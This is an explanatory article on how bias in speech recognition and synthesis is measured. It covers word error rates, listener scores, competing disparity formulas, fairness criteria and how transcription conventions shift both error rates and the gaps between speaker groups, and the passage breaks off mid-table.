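# Measuring bias in speech systems without ground truth: human judgement and user experience as evidence

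## How is a speech system scored, and what is called bias in one?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text. Voice assistants, automatic captions, medical dictation and hands-free computer control all depend on it. Recognisers make more mistakes with some people than with others. Researchers have reported this in several languages for children, older adults, people speaking a second language, Black speakers in the United States and speakers of regional dialects. This difference is usually called bias, although a count of mistakes is not enough to justify the term.

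Text-to-speech (TTS) turns text into a synthetic voice. A speech language model is a language model that responds to audio directly, without first transcribing it. The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) focuses on models that can in principle do any task a user describes in ordinary words, unlike a recogniser or synthesiser built for one job.

Many voice assistants are still a chain of separate programs. A recogniser transcribes the question, a text-only language model writes the answer, and a synthesiser reads it out. The *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) calls this arrangement "cascaded" and lists delay and mismatches between the parts among its drawbacks. In a chain, the speaker's accent can affect the language model's answer only through the recogniser's mistakes, whereas a model that takes in audio could respond to the voice itself. Current models vary in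 how much they do this. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two speech language models with chains built on the same underlying language model. Ultravox was close to indistinguishable from its chain, while Qwen2-Audio gave quite different results from its own.

### Counting wrong words

Developers score a recogniser by comparing its output with a reference transcript, a text that a human has made from the same recording. The reference serves as ground truth, meaning an answer that everyone involved agrees to treat as correct (how far transcribers really agree is a separate matter). The standard score is the word error rate (WER):

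$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of words the recogniser substituted, $D$ the number it deleted, $I$ the number it inserted, and $N$ the number of words in the reference. To find these, a program lines the two texts up in the way that needs the fewest corrections. Suppose a speaker says "she be working late on Friday" and the recogniser returns "she is working late Friday":

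| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | she | be | working | late | on | Friday |
| Output | she | is | working | late | | Friday |
| Error | | substitution | | | deletion | |

That makes one substitution and one deletion over six words, so the WER is 2/6, or 33%. WER can exceed 100% because insertions have no upper limit, so it is not a true percentage. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an Indian-accented speaker. The reference was "boyd was not always popular with rank and file officers", and the recogniser Whisper-large-v3 produced "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of". All twelve words are wrong and the reference has ten words, so the WER is 120%.

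The two errors in the Friday sentence count equally, so the 33% alone doesn't show that only one of them changes the meaning. The sentence means the same thing without "on". But the "be" is a feature of African American English that linguists call habitual "be", and it marks something that happens regularly. The speaker said that a woman usually works late on Fridays, while the output means that she is working late this Friday.

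Recognisers often get habitual "be" wrong. In *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Martin and Tang (2020) tested two systems on 376 instances of habitual "be" and 2,974 of other kinds of "be" from interviews with African American speakers. Google's recogniser, given one utterance at a time, got 33% of the habitual instances and 72% of the others right. The open-source DeepSpeech got 8% and 39% right. Martin and Tang concluded that word error rate (WER) may not be the best measure of accuracy, since it treats all words as equal.

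Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, studied speakers who shorten the end of a word, so that "test" becomes "tes'". The shortening mostly harmed recognition of that one word and had a relatively small effect on the WER of the whole utterance. An utterance could therefore have a fairly low WER even if the system got an important word wrong.

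### Asking listeners

Text-to-speech has no equivalent of the reference transcript for judging whether a voice sounds natural. A sentence can sound right in many ways, so researchers ask people. They usually report a mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings of a recording. In the standard test, as *TTSDS2* (2025) describes it, listeners hear one clip at a time and rate it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). If four listeners give a clip 5, 4, 4 and 3, its MOS is 4.0.

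A mean opinion score (MOS) averages listeners' ratings, so it depends heavily on what researchers ask them to rate. For the technical report *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), raters heard the same script read by five unnamed systems in shuffled order. They judged fluency and clarity of pronunciation on a scale from 1, for nearly unintelligible audio, to 5, for speech that was hard to tell from a real human voice. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) instructs listeners to rate how natural the speech sounds, "as if from a native target-language speaker", and to disregard mispronunciations. Both tests report a MOS, but a badly mispronounced word would lower a clip's score in the first and should not affect it in the second.

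The International Telecommunication Union's standard vocabulary, *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology*, is meant to limit this sort of confusion. It separates scores for listening, talking and conversation, and distinguishes scores given by people from those produced by a predictive model. It does not address another problem, that a MOS cannot be checked against anything outside the listeners' judgements. *PashtoTTS-Bench* deals with this by asking for 16 native listeners and labelling the results unreliable if a statistic of agreement falls below a set level, but listeners who agree can still share a prejudice. Speech language models raise a similar difficulty because most questions have no single correct answer, so somebody has to grade the model's response.

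### Disparity and bias

Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 20% for one speaker group (people classed together by accent, age, gender, race, disability or some other trait) and 30% for another. The ten-point difference is a disparity. Anyone with the recordings, reference transcripts and outputs can recompute it and should get the same number, but this won't settle whether the difference is unfair.

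"Bias" is best kept for differences that somebody has judged unfair. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave a similar definition in 1996, calling computer systems biased if they "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others (quoted in *Situated Data, Situated Systems*, 2020). Statistics can show that a difference is systematic, but judging it unfair requires an argument about what the speakers are owed. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, similarly uses "social bias" to mean systematic and unfair discrimination.

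Much of the technical literature uses the word "bias" more loosely. Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, estimated the bias of a Dutch recogniser as differences in WER between groups. On read speech, WER was 26.1% for native speakers and 55.9% for non-native speakers. It was 35.4% for women and 37.2% for men. Both gaps could be called bias under this usage, although probably few people would find them equally troubling. Markl and McNulty (2022), in *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, use the narrower phrase "predictive bias" for a systematic error disparity between groups of users, which at least makes clear what is being measured.

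A speech system can perform much worse for one group than another without being obviously unfair. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines a fair language model as one whose performance is "equal, or justifiably different, across groups". Whether a difference is justified depends heavily on how the system is used. The Dutch recogniser had a WER of 35.3% on native children reading aloud and 18.4% on native teenagers. That gap would hurt almost nobody in a dictation program for law firms, but it would be a serious fault in a program that teaches seven-year-olds to read.

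A system can also be unfair without a disparity in error rates. Markl and McNulty discuss companies that screen job applicants by their recorded interviews. Such a system might make equally few errors for every group and so pass an audit of error rates. But if it learned from the interviews of people who got hired, it might still mark down anyone who doesn't talk the way they do. More privileged applicants are more likely to have been taught to talk that way.

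Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, argued that calling a system biased always involves a normative judgement that some behaviour is harmful, so papers should state what the harm is, who suffers it and why it is wrong. They read 146 papers on bias in systems for written language, excluding speech, and found that about a third gave no normative reason.

### Two kinds of harm

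Blodgett and colleagues sorted the harms into harms of allocation and harms of representation, a distinction that is now common. A harm of allocation arises when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs. A harm of representation arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists.

Lin and colleagues list two speech examples under allocation: automated speaking tests whose scores vary with the candidate's first language, which can lose someone a university place, and voice log-ins that lock people out of their bank accounts because their voices have aged. They list two more under representation: software that guesses a speaker's gender from pitch and so misgenders transgender people, and the habit of treating one accent as the neutral default and every other as "accented".

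A plain gap in error rates fits less clearly into one category. Lin and colleagues classify it under allocation, because people who get a worse recogniser get a worse service. Blodgett and colleagues classify differences in performance under representation. Both choices can be defended, since a man whose phone keeps misunderstanding him loses time and may also take the failure as a sign of whose speech the makers had in mind. Lin and colleagues also list the gap under representation, because it pushes speakers of non-standard dialects to switch to a more prestigious one to be understood.

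Either way, the gap in performance is a proxy for harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* notes that researchers rarely measure how a model's output affects people in the world, and that they test performance instead because it is easier and because poor performance might be expected to lead to harm. This fits the papers that Blodgett and colleagues read, of which 30 named harms of allocation as a motive but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them.

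### What audits of error rates have found

The best-known disparity audit in speech recognition is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, by Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020). They ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers, matched for age and gender, through recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and found an average WER of 0.35 for the Black speakers and 0.19 for the white speakers. Transcripts with more than half their words wrong, which could be considered useless, made up 23% of those for Black speakers and 1.6% of those for white speakers.

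Those systems date from about 2019. Recognisers have improved a great deal since, but the gaps have been slower to close. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025 on eight sets of recordings of accented English. It compared a standard accent with whichever accent the systems handled worst on average. Averaged over the systems, the gap ran from 9 to 26 percentage points depending on the recordings, and it shrank reliably over the four years in only two of the eight sets. Picking the worst accent makes the gaps large by design, and with only 16 systems, a moderate narrowing of the gap could easily fail a significance test. The study also covers only accents, many of them those of second-language speakers, and does not examine race.

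In a newer study of African American English, Mojarad and Tang found that larger or better-trained versions of a recogniser had a lower WER overall, but the extra errors tied to particular features of the dialect did not consistently get smaller. One such feature is leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy".

Ginjala and colleagues tested nine openly available models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans who all read from the same set of sentences, so that differences in vocabulary could not explain the results. Black speakers had the highest WER in all nine. In Whisper-large-v3, the difference between Black and white speakers was small enough to be due to chance (10.25% against 9.42%). Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most accurate model, had a WER of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers. These error rates are far below those in the 2020 audit, but read speech is much easier to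 transcribe than interviews, so the two audits don't establish a trend.

In the same results, which of two models looks more biased depends on whether their error rates are compared by subtraction or division. Wav2Vec2-large, the oldest type of model in the test, got 41.6% of words wrong for Black speakers and roughly 26% for the group it served best. That gap of about 15 points is much larger than the gap for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which was fewer than 6 points. But the error rate for Wav2Vec2-large's worst-served group was only 1.6 times that of its best-served group, while for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B it was three times. Any Black user would be better off with the newer model, but the recordings can't establish which model is more biased.

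Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared several formulas for bias, using Dutch recognisers. They use "bias" loosely, for any gap in error rates between groups. Most of their advice is about which figures to report, but they end it by saying that "unlike WER, there is no ground-truth in bias (only human judgement)". They therefore advise developers to consider users' feedback and experiences as well, to learn how bias affects people in practice. They collected no such feedback and give no method for gathering it or weighing it against the error rates.

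## Why does bias lack the reference that an error rate has?

Patel and colleagues made their remark about ground truth in a single sentence. The argument behind it is probably that a bias figure needs more than a word error rate (WER) does. A WER needs only two texts, the recogniser's output and the reference transcript. For a bias figure, somebody has to decide which speakers to group together, which group to compare the others with, whether to subtract or divide, how to average, and how big a gap has to be before it matters. Somebody then has to judge whether the remaining gap is unfair.

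The recordings and transcripts don't determine any of these choices, so two careful auditors can start from identical error rates and disagree about which recogniser is more biased. Some of the choices do have better and worse answers, and statistics helps with a few of them.

### Whose errors to compare

Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, ran three recognisers on Fair-speech, a collection of smart-speaker commands from 593 paid speakers. When they compared speakers on one trait at a time, men had roughly twice the error rate of women, and people aged 31 to 45 had a higher error rate than every other age group. Both results looked suspicious, because voices change little in middle age and other studies find much smaller gender gaps. When they compared only groups that matched on all the other recorded traits,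 the age and gender differences disappeared, but Black speakers still had a higher error rate than average. The men in the collection are far more likely than the women to be Black, which probably explains at least part of the original gender gap.

Matching is the right method for finding out which trait goes with the errors. It's less clearly right for finding out which customers get bad service, since each customer has all of their traits at once. The same problem applies to the words people say. If everyone reads the same text, the test isolates the voice, but it misses errors that come from a group's own vocabulary and grammar. Altered recordings that change only the voice isolate it even more.

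Broad groups can also hide differences among their members. Herron and colleagues point out that in the 2020 audit by Koenecke and colleagues, Black speakers from Rochester had error rates comparable to those of white speakers. Narrower groups would reveal such differences more often, but they contain fewer people. Herron and colleagues calculate that an auditor needs about 35 speakers per group to reliably detect a gap of 10 percentage points if individual speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. Collecting more recordings from the same few speakers helps only slightly.

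An auditor must also choose whether to average a group's error rates over recordings or over speakers. Suppose a group has two speakers, one with 90 recordings and a WER of 10%, and the other with 10 recordings and a WER of 50%. The average is 14% over recordings and 30% over speakers. Herron and colleagues argue for averaging over speakers, because recordings from one person aren't independent and a speaker with many recordings shouldn't dominate the group's average. That seems right. Their decision to drop speakers with extreme error rates is more debatable. They reason that an average WER above 100% probably reflects something peculiar to that person. Dropping these speakers is sensible for estimating how a typical member of the group fares, but it removes the people whom the recogniser serves worst, and an auditor concerned about speech impairments would want to include them.

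### Four measures and three verdicts

Patel and colleagues trained a Dutch recogniser on about 430 hours of speech from native adults. They tested it on native children, teenagers and adults over 65, and on non-native teenagers and adults. They also trained versions with augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training recordings to make the speech more varied. The most heavily augmented version used copies at 90% and 110% of normal speed, along with spectral augmentation, which hides random patches of the sound during training.

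They compared four disparity measures, formulas that turn the groups' scores into one figure for how unequal they are. Write $b_g$ for the WER of group $g$, $b_{\min}$ for the WER of the best-scoring group, and $b_{\text{norm}}$ for the WER of the norm group. The norm group consists of the speakers whom developers treat as standard, in this case native adults from the same collection as the training data. The gap to the best group is

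$$b_g - b_{\min} \quad \text{or, as a ratio,} \quad \frac{b_g - b_{\min}}{b_{\min}}$$

and the gap to the norm group is

$$b_g - b_{\text{norm}} \quad \text{or, as a ratio,} \quad \frac{b_g - b_{\text{norm}}}{b_{\text{norm}}}$$

Averaging over the groups then gives one figure for the whole recogniser. These are the error rates, in percent, when people in the five test groups talked to a machine:

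| Speakers | Plain model | Both augmentations | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native children | 48.7 | 38.4 | 10.3 |
| Native teenagers | 38.6 | 26.4 | 12.2 |
| Non-native teenagers | 58.2 | 50.5 | 7.7 |
| Non-native adults | 59.4 | 54.4 | 5.0 |
| Native adults over 65 | 40.9 | 37.2 | 3.7 |
| Norm group | 23.7 | 19.9 | 3.8 |

Augmentation helped everybody. Native teenagers scored best both times, so the gap to the best group is an average over the other four:

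$$\text{Plain: } \frac{10.1 + 19.6 + 20.8 + 2.3}{4} = 13.20$$

$$\text{Augmented: } \frac{12.0 + 24.1 + 28.0 + 10.8}{4} = 18.73$$

The gap to the norm group is an average over all five:

$$\text{Plain: } \frac{25.0 + 14.9 + 34.5 + 35.7 + 17.2}{5} = 25.46$$

$$\text{Augmented: } \frac{18.5 + 6.5 + 30.6 + 34.5 + 17.3}{5} = 21.48$$

So bias went up by one measure and down by the other. Dividing the first pair of sums by five instead of four wouldn't change the direction. The right-hand column of the table shows why the measures disagree. The teenagers improved by 12.2 points and the other four groups by 6.7 on average, so those four fell further behind. The norm group improved by 3.8 points while the five test groups improved by 7.8 on average, so the test groups caught up with it.

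When the gaps are measured as ratios, the average gap to the best group rose from 0.34 to 0.71 after augmentation, while the gap to the norm group stayed at about 1.08. Depending on the formula, augmentation increased the recogniser's bias, reduced it, or left it about the same.

Patel and colleagues recommend the ratio to the best-scoring group, partly because outsiders often don't know what a model's training data contained and so can't identify a norm group. Of the four measures, this one gives the augmented model its worst result, rating it twice as biased even though every group got a better transcript. A non-native adult who just wants a machine to understand her would choose the augmented model. But if she were dictating answers in a timed exam against native teenagers, she might reasonably mind that they had gained more.

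### A bad recogniser that looks unbiased

The same experiment included Whisper small, a recogniser from OpenAI, with no extra training on the Dutch recordings. It did worse than the plain model for all five groups, with error rates of 54.5% for native children, 40.6% for native teenagers, 59.3% for non-native teenagers, 73.1% for non-native adults and 50.9% for adults over 65. Yet its average gap to the norm group was only 1.58 points:

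$$\frac{0.4 - 13.5 + 5.2 + 19.0 - 3.2}{5} = 1.58$$

Whisper got 54.1% of the norm group's words wrong, so the other groups were compared against a low standard. Native teenagers and older adults did better than the norm group, so their differences are negative and cancel most of the 19-point gap for non-native adults in the average. When bias is measured as the gap to the best group, Whisper small scored 18.85, the highest of the five models in the experiment. Patel and colleagues write that it had the lowest bias on all measures, but their figures for speech to a machine contradict this.

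Another problem with this norm group is that its members were talking to other people by telephone, whereas the test groups were talking to a machine. Some of the errors on the norm group's speech may come from the telephone line or the casual talk, and the error rates alone cannot separate these causes from any effect of who was speaking.

Ležovičová (2024), in *How to measure bias in automatic speech recognition system?*, a student thesis on the same models, objects to norm groups on ethical grounds, because calling one group the norm treats everyone else's speech as a deviation. Ležovičová instead compares each group with the average of all the groups. One version of this measure counts any distance above or below the average as bias. For the plain model above, native teenagers had about 21% fewer errors than the five-group average and non-native adults about 21% more, so the best-served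 and worst-served groups would come out as almost equally "biased". Using the average removes one questionable assumption, but this version of the measure seems to hide which groups are worse off.

Another possible repair is to count the overall error rate as well as the gaps. van Vliet (2024), in *Integrating Base Performance and Performance Differences in Automatic Speech Recognition Metrics*, tried this with a weighted sum of the two. van Vliet tested 100 settings of the weights and kept the one that produced the lowest bias. That setting gave the gaps a weight of zero, so the new bias measure was just the average error rate. van Vliet acknowledges this and attributes it to the lack of any known true amount of bias to check the weights against. Developers tuning a recogniser do have such a reference, because they can see whether a change brings its output closer to the transcript.

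More recent work has the same gap in it. *Normal-Anchored First-Order Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning based Whisper Fine-Tuning* (2026), on recognising the speech of people with cleft lip and palate, uses a fairness score for two groups:

$$FS = -\alpha \cdot (\text{average error rate}) - \beta \cdot (\text{difference in error rate})$$

A higher score means a fairer system, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can be any non-negative numbers. Suppose one recogniser has error rates of 10% and 20% for two groups, and another has 18% and 20%. With both weights at 1, they score −25 and −21, so the second counts as fairer even though it serves one group worse and the other no better. Raising $\alpha$ to 3 changes the scores to −55 and −59, and the first then counts as fairer.

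### Subtracting and dividing

Researchers have long argued about whether to measure health inequality with differences or ratios. In *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007) compared the two using data on child deaths, immunisation and maternity care in 43 countries. They note that the choice can influence the conclusion and that there is no consensus on which measure is most meaningful.

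The difference and the ratio between groups often move in opposite directions when performance improves for every group. Performance improved for every group between Wav2Vec2-large and the newer Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, but the newer model had the smaller difference and the larger ratio. According to *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, presenting only one of the two measures could bias readers' judgements about progress, and reviews typically recommend reporting both.

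If every wrong word takes about the same effort to fix, a ten-point difference in error rates means ten extra corrections per hundred words, whatever the starting level, so the difference is a better guide to the extra work than the ratio. The ratio shows how unevenly the remaining errors fall, which might matter more to someone asking whose speech the developers neglected. However, the ratio changes depending on whether we count errors or correct words. Error rates of 2% and 1% differ by one point and have a ratio of 2. The corresponding shares of correct words, 98% and 99%, also differ by one point, but their ratio is close to 1.

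### When the gap itself is wrong

Some errors in these figures have nothing to do with value judgements. A disparity has a true size, roughly what an auditor would find with unlimited recordings, and a small test can get it wrong. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that the common summary measures systematically overestimate disparities.

Imagine 100 groups of 50 people, with a system that is right 80% of the time for every group. Chance alone will push each group's observed accuracy up or down, typically by about 6 points. The groups will look unequal although they aren't. For the variance, a standard measure of spread, Lum and colleagues worked out the size of the exaggeration:

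$$E[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \text{average sampling variance}$$

Here $E$ is the average over many repetitions of the test. The sampling variance is the part due to chance, and it's larger for smaller groups. In their simulations, the largest gap, the ratio of the highest score to the lowest and the other measures they tried were also too high. In an audit of many small groups, the best group's score is probably partly due to luck, and every gap measured from it will include that luck.

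An analyst who knows the variance can estimate the part of a measured disparity that is due to chance and subtract it. Putting a margin of error on the result is harder, because the usual method, bootstrapping, draws repeated samples from the data to see how much the answer changes, and this adds more noise. In 1,000 simulation runs where all groups were equal, ordinary 95% intervals never contained the right answer. After a second correction, they contained it more than 99% of the time. On real census records, the uncorrected method showed clear disparities by race and age in how often a model correctly identified high earners, but the corrected intervals included zero.

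This works because there is a true disparity to estimate, and in a simulation the researcher knows its value and can compare the estimate with it. Nobody can check a verdict of bias this way. Lum and colleagues add that their measurements "cannot tell us whether the observed disparities are acceptable", or whether the auditor has picked the right groups.

### Measuring something nobody can observe

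Psychologists face a version of this problem when they measure intelligence, and they address it by asking about construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures its intended concept. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the idea into research on computer systems. They divide it into seven aspects, including whether the results look plausible, whether the measure covers all of the concept, whether it agrees with measures that researchers have already validated, and what happens when people use it.

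In one of their examples, some American hospitals used programs to find the patients who most needed extra care. The programs predicted each patient's future costs and treated high cost as high need. But Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than equally sick white patients. In one program, only 18% of the patients picked out for extra help were Black. Even with perfectly accurate cost predictions, the program would still go wrong, because cost was a poor measure of need.

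A gap in WER can be questioned in the same way. For example, it might miss harms that come from a few important words, or fail to predict which users give up on the product. An auditor can check for such problems without an answer key, and several of these checks need evidence from the people affected. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree.

They also warn against checking a new measure against old ones that nobody has properly validated, since all of them may share a mistake. The warning applies to van Vliet, who was encouraged that the new measures ranked the Dutch groups much as Patel and colleagues had. All these measures start from the same word error rates, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them captures unfairness.

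Another reason fairness is harder to measure than height or income is that people hold conflicting ideas of what it is. Jacobs and Wallach call such a concept "essentially contested". Two researchers with rival formulas may both measure correctly but disagree about values. Jacobs and Wallach think these disagreements should be debated openly as disagreements about values, because putting them in mathematical form shuts out most of the people the system affects.

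### Criteria that need a correct answer

Lin and colleagues set out seven formal definitions of fairness for speech technology, and only some of them need a correct answer for each person.

Demographic parity asks only that a system give a favourable decision equally often to each group. If $\hat{Y}=1$ means that an automated speaking test passes a candidate, and $A$ is the candidate's group, the condition is

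$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

Anyone with a list of results can check this without knowing who deserved to pass. Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as an improvement, brings in the true outcome $Y$:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

Competent candidates must have the same chance of passing in every group, and so must incompetent candidates. Checking this requires knowing which candidates are competent.

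The two criteria conflict whenever the groups really differ. Suppose 80 of 100 candidates in one group are competent and 50 of 100 in another. A flawless test passes 80 and 50, which satisfies equalised odds and breaks demographic parity. More generally, let $p$ be the share of a group that is competent, $t$ the chance that a competent candidate passes, and $f$ the chance that an incompetent one does. The group's pass rate is

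$$tp + f(1-p) = f + p(t-f)$$

Under equalised odds, $t$ and $f$ are the same for both groups. If $p$ differs between the groups, their pass rates match only when $t = f$, and then the test is no better than chance.

Knowing the correct answers doesn't settle whether a test is biased either. Suppose an imperfect test passes 90% of competent candidates and 20% of incompetent ones in both groups, so that equalised odds holds. If 80 of 100 candidates in the stronger group are competent, 76 pass, of whom 72 (95%) are competent. If 50 of 100 in the weaker group are competent, 55 pass, of whom 45 (82%) are competent. An employer therefore has less reason to trust a pass from the weaker group. The test fails predictive parity, which requires a result to mean the same thing in every group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved a closely related result, that risk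 scores can mean the same thing in each group and also have balanced errors only if the groups' underlying rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

This conflict came to public attention through COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica called it unfair because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk far more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both sides could check who was later arrested again, though that isn't the same as who committed a crime. The records supported both claims but didn't show which one mattered for fairness.

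Comparing error rates across groups of speakers requires a correct transcript. Herron and colleagues call this comparison "statistical parity", another name for demographic parity, because it requires equal averages. The label could mislead, because checking demographic parity doesn't require a transcript. For example, a company could check whether a voice assistant replies "sorry, I didn't catch that" equally often to every group just by counting those replies. But an assistant could pass that check while confidently mishearing one group far more often than the others.

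### Objections

People can define fairness for a recogniser as equal error rates, and outsiders could then check a company's promise to keep every gap below five points. But this definition would count a recogniser that always returned a blank page as fair, because it would delete every word and have a WER of 100% for everyone. Hardt and colleagues mention the equivalent for equalised odds, which a program can always satisfy by giving everyone the same answer. The definition also leaves open whether to compare error rates by subtracting or dividing, and what to do about inequality between groups that nobody thought to define.

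The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Lazar and Stone's view that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and somebody could improve it for that group without unreasonably harming its predictions for others. This fits how many people react to the gaps in speech recognition, and unlike a bare demand for equality, it gives no reason to make the system worse for anyone. But to apply it, an auditor has to know which groups are disadvantaged, what improvements were possible and how much harm to predictions for others is unreasonable, and a test set contains none of this information.

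A second objection is that disagreement proves very little. Doctors once disagreed about what causes stomach ulcers, even though there was a right answer all along. This is a fair point, and the argument so far doesn't show that there are no facts about fairness. It supports only the claim that, if there are moral facts about speech recognisers, nobody has them in a form that everyone involved accepts and can score a system against.

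Some judgements about bias are still better than others. If an emergency line kept a recogniser that regularly misheard Black callers when another at the same price didn't, almost anyone would call that unfair without needing a formula. People can give reasons for such judgements, and facts about costs, alternatives and consequences can strengthen or undermine them. Researchers can use surveys to study how far people agree in less obvious cases.

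The most practical reply is that legislators and courts could set a threshold for speech systems, as they regularly do where no natural one exists. Hardt and colleagues mention the "80% rule" from American discrimination law, under which a selection process is suspect when one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. The 2020 audit found an average WER of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The recognisers barely pass the rule if success is measured by words recognised correctly, since the rates are roughly 65% and 81%, and 65 is just over 80% of 81. They fail badly if the rule is applied to error rates instead, because the white speakers' rate is only 54% of the Black speakers' rate.

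The rule was not meant for counting words, and a legislature could write a better one that names the formula, the groups and the limit. Auditors would then have a ground truth for whether a recogniser complied, but not for whether it was biased, just as a speed limit settles who was speeding but not what speed is safe. Critics could still coherently argue that the rule's limit was too lax.

Reference transcripts also rest partly on convention, since somebody has to decide whether to write down every "um", but the recording rules out nearly every word at any given moment. There is no comparable evidence for choosing 80% over 75%.

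## How firm is the error rate's own reference?

Two people who hear every word of a recording correctly can still transcribe it differently if they follow different transcription conventions, which are rules for writing speech down. Verbatim transcription keeps everything the speaker said, including fillers such as "um", repetitions and false starts. Non-verbatim transcription, which some researchers call "clean" or "intended", leaves these out and tidies the grammar. Legal transcription keeps wording that could matter as evidence, such as a hedge, but corrects slips such as a word started twice.

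Suppose a witness is describing a driver. Here is one sentence under each convention, with the word error rate (WER) of two imaginary recognisers. One prints exactly the verbatim text and the other exactly the non-verbatim text:

| Convention | Reference transcript | WER, verbatim output | WER, non-verbatim output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | um he was go- going kind of fast | 0% | 50% |
| Legal | um he was going kind of fast | 14% | 43% |
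| Non-verbatim | he was going fast | 100% | 0% |

Neither recogniser has misheard anything. The scores are extreme because the sentence is short and full of hesitation. Real transcribers also vary in the details. Some legal transcribers would drop the "um", and some non-verbatim ones would keep "kind of". The transcription company Rev reports in *Reverb* (2024) that caption readers prefer a style about halfway between verbatim and non-verbatim.

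### How far the convention moves an error rate

The standard test sets follow different transcription conventions. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) examined two popular ones in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*. The references for TED-LIUM, a collection of talks, include repetitions but omit fillers and cut-off words, while those for AMI, a collection of meetings, include all three. Wagner and colleagues made verbatim and non-verbatim references for both sets. The two versions contained the same content words but differed by 3.7% WER on the talks and 12.1% on the meetings. Whisper's WER on the talks was 5.7% or 7.3%, depending on the reference.

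*asr_eval* (2026), which describes a scoring tool, estimates that even in high-quality recordings, 1–2% of words have more than one acceptable written form. This hardly mattered when recognisers got a fifth of words wrong, but if a recogniser has a WER of 3%, around half of its counted errors could be acceptable alternatives.

The convention can also change which product looks best. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation software, some of it with settings that clean up the user's speech. One clean-up setting was clearly ahead of the others when the reference was the message the user meant to send, but none was clearly ahead when the reference was what the user had actually said.

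One remedy is to accept more than one transcript. In *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024) obtained a verbatim and a non-verbatim transcript of 16 hours of American podcasts and 10 hours of company earnings calls. They merged each pair into a single reference that accepts either version wherever the two differ. On the podcasts, OpenAI's recogniser had a WER of 11.2% against the verbatim transcripts, 9.6% against the non-verbatim ones and 5.5% against the merged reference. The last figure is much lower because a recogniser can keep the repetitions in one sentence and drop them in the next, and the merged reference allows both. Using rules to delete fillers, repetitions and phrases like "you know" from both the output and the verbatim reference only lowered the WER from 11.2% to 9.2%.

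On the earnings calls, Rev's recogniser scored best against each kind of transcript when set to the matching style. Against the merged reference, OpenAI's recogniser had the lower error rate, at 4.5% to Rev's 5.3%. McNamara and colleagues, who work at Rev, conclude that Rev's recogniser was better at matching the style of the transcripts and OpenAI's was better at capturing the content.

The merged score isn't the true error rate either. Each added reference introduces more acceptable answers, including any words the transcriber misheard, so it can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, apart from quirks of the alignment program. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that with three or more transcripts, the transcribers should in effect vote. They didn't compare speaker groups, so their results can't show whether the convention affects a disparity.

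### How far it moves a disparity

Choi, Teleki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Single Ground Truth*, using about nine hours of interviews from AphasiaBank. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that fills speech with pauses, restarts and wrong words. The recordings covered 30 speakers with aphasia and 29 controls without it. Of the 30, 18 had fluent aphasia and 12 had non-fluent aphasia, in which speech is halting and effortful. Rev's transcribers wrote out all the recordings in verbatim, non-verbatim and legal styles.

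Choi and colleagues then scored seven system configurations against each set of transcripts: five versions of Rev's recogniser with different output styles, Whisper-large-v3, and CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper trained to keep hesitations. The older Rev recogniser, in verbatim mode, had a WER of 9.81% against the verbatim references, 10.46% against the legal ones and 17.38% against the non-verbatim ones. The increase came from insertions, which rose from 2.18% to 12.26% because every "um" the recogniser correctly printed counted as an extra word.

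The disparity moved too. These are the results for the same recogniser in its two output styles:

| Output style | References | Control WER | Non-fluent aphasia WER | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Verbatim | 4.03 | 17.53 | 13.50 | 4.3 |
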